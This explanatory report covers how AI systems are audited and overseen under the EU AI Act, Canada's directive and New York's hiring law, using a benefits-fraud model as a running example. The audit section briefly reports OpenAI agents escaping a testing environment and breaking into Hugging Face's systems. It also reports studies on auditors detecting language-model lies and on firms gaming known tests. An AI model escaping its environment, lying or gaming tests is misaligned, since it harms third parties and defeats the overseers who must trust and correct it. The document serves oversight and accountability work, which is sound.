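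Once the system is in use, the deployer must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a fraud model, because an investigation and appeal can easily take longer, and without the logs the office can't compare the model's flags with the final outcomes. The office would also have to keep checking some claims at random, as the Swedish agency did, to find fraud that the model didn't flag.

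Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system in proportion to its risks. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, including data that deployers "may" provide, so its monitoring depends partly on their cooperation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the high-risk rules apply to Annex III uses. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists 2 August 2026 as the start of the monitoring duty for some Annex I products, two years before the rules that classify those products as high-risk take effect. It's unclear how a provider should apply the duty in the meantime.

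A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use, which is easier if the old procedure still exists. The sepsis researchers wanted to run both versions of the model silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A benefits office that no longer has staff who can select claims without the model would face similar pressure to keep using it.

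### What standards can settle

Article 9 doesn't set a minimum accuracy for systems. Much of the detail will come from two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has formally cited one of their standards, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a general AI standard can't set meaningful accuracy thresholds, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that define what a provider has to measure and document, and sector profiles that set the required results. A profile for a clinical tool might require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated rates of disease. A similar profile for benefits could require results at a realistic rate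 of fraud, so a test on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims would not be enough.

However, a sector profile could not set one threshold that suits every hospital. The four health systems in the sepsis study used the same product, yet they needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases. A profile could instead require each hospital to find its own threshold.

Bisconti and Galisai also want providers to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation, such as retraining the model, a change in its data sources or a shift in the conditions of use. In the example with 1% fraud, where the model flags about 11% of claims, the office could commit to retesting if that share rises above 15% or whenever it introduces a new claim form. Committing beforehand makes it harder to avoid a retest when one would be inconvenient. Where nobody knows the right threshold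 yet, they suggest releasing the system in stages, starting with a few users, and monitoring for early signs of harm.

### What the law asks of human supervisors

Testing measures how a system performs over many cases, while a human supervisor is supposed to catch individual failures. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

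The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose supervisors who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An investigator who needs a manager's signature to clear a flag and must meet a quota for completed investigations may have too little authority and support.

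The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this second check for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match there can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

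Canada's directive on automated decisions sets human involvement by impact level. At Levels I and II, a system can make a decision without a person's direct involvement. According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), departments using high-risk systems (Levels III and IV) must provide for human intervention during the process and leave the final decision to a person. Level III systems also undergo peer review, according to Etemad. So if one extra mitigation point lowers the benefits office's fraud model to Level II, the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision.

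Both sets of rules cover the supervisor's position more than the results of supervision. Article 14 requires the provider to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that supervisors catch errors.

### Whether people catch a system's errors

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, more than half of them laws or bills, and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. Green concluded that most people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for.

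Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In experiments with predictive algorithms, participants had trouble judging how accurate a prediction was, so they dismissed some good advice and accepted some bad advice. The advice could make their predictions more accurate on average, but when they departed from it, they typically made the prediction worse.

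Studies of real institutions found that human supervisors sometimes trust a tool too much and sometimes add a bias of their own when they override it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode risk scores, mainly to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

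However, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child welfare staff who use a score to help decide which reports to investigate overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This may be because staff have information about a family that the score leaves out. If so, supervision should work better where the supervisor has independent evidence, and an investigator who sees only the flagged form and the score would struggle to catch errors.

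In the experiments Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones more. In one study, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its mistakes. An explanation that helps a claimant contest a decision may thus do little for the official who makes it, though several policies recommend giving supervisors more information about the system. Training reduces automation bias somewhat but does not remove it. Asking people to make a provisional judgement before they see the system's suggestion has had better results, and a benefits office could do this cheaply by hiding the flag until the investigator has read the claim.

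Some of these experiments used simulated decisions, in which nobody's liberty or income was at stake, and all of them predate 2022. They do not cover current language models, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Those reasons might make errors easier to check or more persuasive, and the older studies cannot show which.

Even a fairly good supervisor can leave many people harmed when most flags are wrong. In the example with 1% fraud, the model flags 990 honest claimants. If investigators clear nine in ten of them, the office still wrongly penalises 99 people, more than the 90 fraudulent claims the model found.

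### Whether oversight duties legitimise faulty systems

Green's larger objection is that these duties can do harm even though they look like a safeguard. Lawmakers may allow an algorithm they would otherwise reject because they assume a person will correct its errors. The duties also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the technology blamed its users. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

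In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to justify those changes. The score therefore needs testing even when judges use their own discretion.

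Under Green's proposal, an agency could still use human supervisors, but it would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned supervision works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. For the benefits office, the evidence could come from a trial in which investigators receive flagged and randomly chosen claims without knowing which are which. If they find fraud much more often when they can see the flag, the flag is probably influencing their judgement.

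One reply is that the AI Act does not rely on supervisors alone. Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after the other requirements, such as testing and data quality, have been applied. This answers the charge that the law substitutes a supervisor for a sound system, at least as the law is written. The charge about evidence remains, because a provider can satisfy the design requirements without measuring how many errors supervisors catch.

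Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of human involvement. An official can also hear an unusual explanation, apply a rule with some flexibility and take responsibility for the result. Green accepts the value of discretion and would leave decisions that depend heavily on it mainly or wholly to people. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person reviewing a machine's output can exercise that discretion properly. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that a rushed investigator with a score on the screen can do so.

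Green also argues that even perfect supervision would not make every system acceptable, because some uses are unjust even when they are accurate. This is a sound argument for prohibiting those uses, but not against supervising the permitted ones. In practice, supervision of permitted uses is weak because organisations rarely have a good measure of how well it works. The right amount of disagreement with an algorithm depends on the base rate, though some guidance treats frequent agreement as a warning sign. With the fraud model, investigators should clear about 1 flag in 10 if half of claims are fraudulent, and 11 in 12 if only 1% are. An office that doesn't know its own fraud rate can't tell whether its investigators are correcting the model or just approving what it flags.

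## How the depth, access and independence of an audit are set

The benefits office could learn the fraud rate among its claims by having investigators check a random sample. But its staff would then be judging its own model, and the office would have an interest in a good result. An outside audit removes part of that problem, but audits differ so much that having one guarantees little. One auditor may spend an afternoon comparing two percentages supplied by the office, while another spends months reading case files, repeating tests and interviewing investigators.

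### The parts of an audit

An audit needs criteria, a scope, access, evidence, an auditor, a report and some consequence. The requirements for each can be light or demanding, as the office's fraud model shows.

| Part | Light version | Demanding version | When the extra cost is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | One formula, such as a ratio of selection rates | Required results for each group, plus rules on governance and appeals | A single number could miss serious harm to a few people |
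| Scope | The model alone | The model, the score threshold, the investigators and the appeals | The harm depends on what staff do with the output |
| Access | Test queries, or figures from the office | Case records, the model's internals, documents and interviews | Outputs can't answer the question, or the office has a reason to conceal something |
| Evidence | A few case files | Large random samples, and tests that the auditor repeats | Failures are rare but grave |
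| Auditor | The office's own staff | An outside body that the office neither chooses nor pays | A bad result would cost the office money or reputation |
| Report | Pass or fail, for managers only | Published findings with methods, limits and an expiry date | Outsiders have to rely on the result |
| Consequence | Advice | A deadline for corrections and a power to suspend the model | The office could gain by ignoring the findings |

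A rule-maker can adjust the depth, access and independence of an audit separately. For a system that routes letters, a colleague from another team could check a small sample of letters once a year. If appeals started to go missing, the office would need a much larger sample of appeals but not an inspection of the model's code.

Strict requirements for one part of an audit can't make up for light requirements for another. For example, an auditor may have full access to the fraud model, but if the only criterion is whether it flags men and women equally often, the report will not cover seasonal workers.

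The evidence also has to match the claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when images contain a stated amount of noise. A test can show whether it does, but a test with noise does not show how the classifier performs in fog, so an auditor must also judge whether the test is enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw.

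Even a careful audit can mislead if its scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A company may run dozens of versions of a model, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Or the auditor may test the right model with a strict safety filter that the company later relaxes. At the benefits office, an auditor could approve the fraud model at a threshold of 80, and a manager could lower it to 60 the following week. The finding about the model would still be correct, but many more families would face an investigation.

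### Records that have to exist beforehand

An auditor can examine only the records that someone has kept. Suppose a claimant complains in March about a claim that was flagged the previous June. To check the complaint, the auditor needs the claim as the model received it, the score, the threshold at the time, the version of the model and the investigator's decision. If the office has since updated the model and kept no record of earlier versions, the auditor can test only the current one, which may treat the claim differently.

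Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what such logs contain, including inputs and outputs, the system's confidence, the model version, the data sources the system consulted and any actions it took through other software. For remote biometric identification, the log would also include the names of the people who confirmed a match. They also want synchronised clocks and protection against tampering, which matters because the organisation under audit usually controls the log.

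Keeping test data lets an auditor compare versions of a model. If the office keeps the claims it used for a test in March, an auditor can run the same claims through the model in November and see whether an update introduced new mistakes. This works only if nobody has trained the model on those claims in the meantime, since it could then do well on them but badly on new ones. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that providers supply a ready-made test environment, so that a third party can repeat the provider's tests without rebuilding the whole system.

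These records are easy to keep and often impossible to reconstruct, yet many organisations don't keep them. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, particularly when they work on several projects at once. The developer has to do the work now, while the benefit goes to an auditor who may never come. That is a good argument for a legal duty to keep records, like the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months. Privacy is a reason to limit the duty, because a full log of benefit claims contains information about sick children. The office could keep complete records for a random sample of claims and delete the rest sooner, which would preserve most of the statistical evidence but not the evidence for every complaint.

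### What outputs, internals and documents reveal

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
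- Outside-the-box access covers the development and use of the system, including its training data, source code, internal test results and deployment.

They argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter and may miss a rare failure. Outputs alone also don't show whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its worst answers. And a company that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.

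With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would most alter the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that a model does not normally display. Documents help an auditor choose what to test. If the benefits office's files show that the training data contained almost no self-employed claimants, the auditor knows to examine their claims first.

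*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. Unlike documents, outputs are direct evidence of what a system does, and an auditor can obtain them without knowing how the system works inside. This is compatible with the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not sufficient. Neither argument shows how much an auditor gains from each further level of access, which matters because companies resist deeper access to protect trade secrets and personal data.

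Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured that gain. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood for its computing power. They compared the results on three tasks.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor network was large enough, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has most of the information it needs.

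In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, and the auditor had to detect the substitution. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, with an AUC (the measure used for the sepsis models) of about 0.50, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised the AUC to roughly 0.69 on average. Internal values that fit the input are harder to fake than an answer.

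The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the auditor reached an average AUC of 0.90. Access to one internal layer raised this to 0.98 with the same number of transcripts, and gave 0.92 with 100. Further layers added little for most models. But when the researchers tested auditors with full access on kinds of lies absent from the auditors' training, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would be far too confident in a finding of no lies.

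These were simulations, two of them on very small models, and better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. Still, the results give regulators a reason to set an auditor's access according to the question the audit has to answer. An auditor checking whether the fraud model selects women more often than men needs many case records but, as the Swedish investigation showed, not the code. To check whether the office supplied genuine records, the auditor needs something the office can't easily fake.

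The auditors with the most independence usually have the least access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often work with black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. Secure arrangements can reduce this trade-off. Casper and colleagues describe access that lets auditors run any analysis they like on a model but not copy its weights. Auditors can also work on company premises or on monitored computers. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

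Auditors can learn from interviews what documents leave out. For example, a policy may say that investigators are free to clear any flag, but the investigators may explain that their manager questions everyone who clears more than half. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what pressures, can better judge how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

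For developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that combines access, time and evidence. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
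| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and processes, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
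| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records as well | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A typical Level 1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Level 4 uses ideas from arms control and is meant to convince even a rival government that expects cheating.

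Under the proposal, every frontier developer would undergo at least a Level 1 audit, and the most advanced few would soon move up to Level 2. A higher level is justified when a wrong conclusion would do great harm or the company has a strong incentive to deceive. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought Level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

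Practice can fall far short of this. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An inquiry into one incident has a narrower purpose than an audit of a company, but even a Level 1 audit includes queries to the model and usually takes longer than six days.

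### How many clean tests a claim needs

How much evidence an audit needs depends on how rare failures must be. Suppose the benefits office claims that its routing model sends fewer than 1 in 1,000 appeals to the wrong team. An auditor who checks 100 appeals and finds no mistakes has not confirmed this, because a model that misroutes exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the same check about 90% of the time.

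If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 clean trials, the upper bound is about 3%. The auditor needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If a single failure turns up, the auditor needs about 4,750 trials in total to support the 1 in 1,000 claim.

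The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty copies of each of 100 letters do not count as 3,000 trials. Finding no failures across all appeals may prove little about a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 appeals were handwritten, the upper bound on the failure rate for handwritten appeals is about 10%. The office would need a separate, larger sample of them, which is worth collecting if older claimants could lose their right to appeal.

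The formula applies only to cases drawn at random, so it doesn't cover cases chosen by someone looking for a weakness. A fraud model that makes no mistakes on 3,000 ordinary claims may still fail every time a claimant uses a particular trick. Finding that trick takes a deliberate search, which white-box access makes more efficient.

### Who has to check under three sets of rules

Before a provider sells a high-risk system in the EU or puts it into service, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Bisconti and Galisai note that EU product law offers several routes, from a company's own internal control to full quality assurance with a third party. Under Article 43, the route depends mainly on the type of system.

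For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including benefits, employment and education, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether it developed the AI system as documented. Article 43 does not require outside assessors for these areas, although Verma and colleagues describe them as responsible there too.

Biometric systems are an exception, because their provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the relevant EU standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body.

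Because the benefits office became the provider of its fraud model, it would assess the model itself. A model that can put thousands of families under investigation could therefore go into use before any outsider has tested it. One argument for self-assessment is that outside assessors are scarce, so requiring them would delay useful products. A national authority can inspect the system later, but that does little to protect families the model flags in the meantime. Verma and colleagues also note that outsiders have little trust in internal audits, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

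Canada's directive on automated decisions adds an outside opinion without requiring a full audit. In its original 2019 version, a department needed at least one peer reviewer at Levels II and III and more extensive review at Level IV. The reviewer could be an academic, a government expert, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. The fraud model would have needed a review at either Level II or Level III, so the extra mitigation point that lowers its level would not have changed this requirement. A reviewer can spot a poor design before it harms anyone. But the department could choose the reviewer, and a review before launch can't show how the system performs a year later.

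The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about who does the audit and how often. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks of their recommendation systems. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

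| | AI Act, most Annex III uses | Canada's directive, 2019 version | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider | A peer reviewer, from Level II | An independent auditor |
| Who chooses the checker | The provider | The department | The platform |
| When | Before use, and after a substantial change | Before use | At least once a year |
| Result | A declaration that the system complies | Expert comments | A positive, qualified or negative opinion |

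If the opinion on a platform is not fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to explain how it will follow them or why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, but can remove confidential information. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act.

Size is a reasonable basis for these yearly audits, because large platforms can afford them and one design decision can affect tens of millions of people. The same threshold would suit public benefits poorly, because a model that affects only 50,000 claimants may harm each of them far more than a bad video recommendation would.

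### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but leaves several parts of them weak. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024).

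Suppose a tool selects 28% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants:

- impact ratio = 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. But when the groups are small, a few decisions can change the ratio noticeably. With 50 applicants in each group, these rates mean that the tool selected 14 women and 20 men, and selecting two more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares selections or rejections. The tool rejected 72% of women and 60% of men, and dividing the smaller rejection rate by the larger gives 0.83, which looks acceptable. An auditor of the benefits office's fraud model would have to decide explicitly which rates to compare, because the people that model selects are the ones it may harm.

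Many hiring tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the city's rule requires auditors to compare how often members of each group score above the median. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023) argued that the city's proposed measures miss differences across the range of scores and can underestimate bias. For example, two groups could score above the median equally often, yet an employer that interviews only the top 5% might see almost nobody from one of them.

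Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaching it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors can go beyond the required statistics. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for the law that also cover governance and risk assessment.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers responded during the law's first months. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

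The other 95% may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer would be covered if it gave the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 30%, but not if it reversed those weights. Applicants can't see the weights. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

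Employers also had a reason not to publish, because a report could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than a penalty under Local Law 144. The maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them or that publishing was too risky. The public reports therefore can't show how common unequal selection is.

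More audits appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024 and described how difficult the search was. The city has no central register of audits, so nobody knows how many more exist. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it defined key matters poorly.

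The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city department responsible for enforcement, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and most never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one call in which the operator suggested complaining to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

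The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found very little wrong. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving, among other things, the data, the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. Because all 32 had published audits, the sample can't show how companies without published audits behaved.

Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, part of the failure came from how the city enforced the law rather than from the law's wording. The department denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part,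 but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals matter because applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain.

The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and the city has since put more resources into enforcement in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. Algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated employment tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff should ease the shortage the department cited in 2025, but it will still find unpublished audits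 only if it looks for them.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An auditor who is formally independent may still need the audited company's goodwill. If the company pays, the auditor may hope for another contract. An unpaid research group can face similar pressure, because the company decides whether the group gets access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for clients may lead auditors to approve whatever they see, and argue that this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

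The simplest safeguard of an auditor's independence is a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires this for platform audits. It also bars auditors from selling related non-audit services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules are useful, but the platform still hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

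Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are harder to apply in frontier AI than in other professions. Those professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. But an audit firm whose only clients were three AI companies would get about a third of its income from each. It could stay under the limit only by having many other clients or doing other kinds of work.

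Finding independent experts is similarly difficult because many specialists have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings. This is a reasonable compromise while the field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time as safety evaluators outside the companies.

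Separating payment from the choice of auditor would go further. Insurers could pay, or companies could contribute to a fund managed by a regulator. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate findings because they bear the cost of accidents, but only when those accidents lead to claims. A family that waits two months for its benefits and never sues costs the insurer nothing. A fund under an independent regulator would therefore suit a public benefits model better. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment arrangement, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year.

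They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal and which inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. An AI equivalent could accredit auditors, recheck some of their work and withdraw accreditation. The New York case supports rechecking, because the Comptroller found potential violations in audits that the city had largely accepted. The next section covers related state laws on frontier audits and the registration of auditors.

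Rechecking requires agreement on what a good audit is, and AI makes that difficult. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so two competent laboratories may get different results. They suggest that standards should require measured properties, such as an error rate, to stay within a stated margin, rather than require identical outputs. If one auditor finds that the fraud model wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants and another finds 10.4%, the difference may be chance, but if the second finds 18%, the difference needs an explanation.

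There is already considerable agreement on what audit methods should cover. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners' comments led to another requirement, on components that outside suppliers control. The ratings show that practitioners consider the requirements sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more faults.

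Good standards and an independent auditor achieve little if the organisation can ignore the result. Sweden's benefits agency, for example, rejected its inspectorate's finding that a model treated people unequally, and kept using the model for years. A requirement to correct the fault or suspend the model within a fixed time would have forced the agency to act or to challenge the finding before someone with the authority to rule on it.

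## Rules for general-purpose models that have no single setting

Almost every duty that applies to the benefits office's fraud model arises because the office uses it to select claimants for investigation. Suppose the supplier had built the original letter-routing product on a large language model from another company, which sells the same model to hospitals, law firms and schools. That company can't measure how often the model would wrongly flag an honest claimant, because it has no benefit claims to test it on and may never have heard of the office. It also can't set one level of human supervision that suits every customer, because a teacher checking a worksheet needs much less than an investigator deciding whether to stop a family's benefits.

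If duties depend on the setting, the developer of a general-purpose model has almost none. Yet only the developer controls the training data, the safeguards inside the model and the security of its weights, and a flaw in any of these can affect every customer at once. Legislators have therefore decided whom to regulate based instead on the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, the company's revenue and the number of users.

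### Thresholds in place of a setting

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A common estimate for language models is:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. This model would be well above that threshold but below half of California's SB 53 threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

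| Rule | Size of the model | Size of the company | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations, in European Commission guidance | No threshold | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | No threshold | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue for the fullest duties | 1 January 2026 |
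| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator doesn't have to test the finished model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can pick up much of the larger one's skill. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also notes a shift towards agents and towards test-time scaling, where a model does more computation while answering. SB 53's threshold includes the operations spent on later fine-tuning but not those spent on answering, so a model can become more capable in use without getting closer to the threshold.

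A model's abilities are closer than its training compute to what legislators worry about. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk, partly on the basis of what it can do. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule covers it, and a developer that wants to avoid the rule has little reason to test thoroughly.

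The number of users shows how many people a fault could reach. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and this impact counts towards designation. A user count misses models that a company does not release, however powerful they are.

Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 combines it with compute, so that only developers with revenues above $500 million must publish a safety framework. This spares small firms the cost, but it misses a well-funded start-up that has trained a powerful model and sold little. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would take on the fullest duties only in 2028. The July 2026 version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act,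 instead tied coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That would cover the start-up, but not someone who spends little to adapt a powerful model that another company has released.

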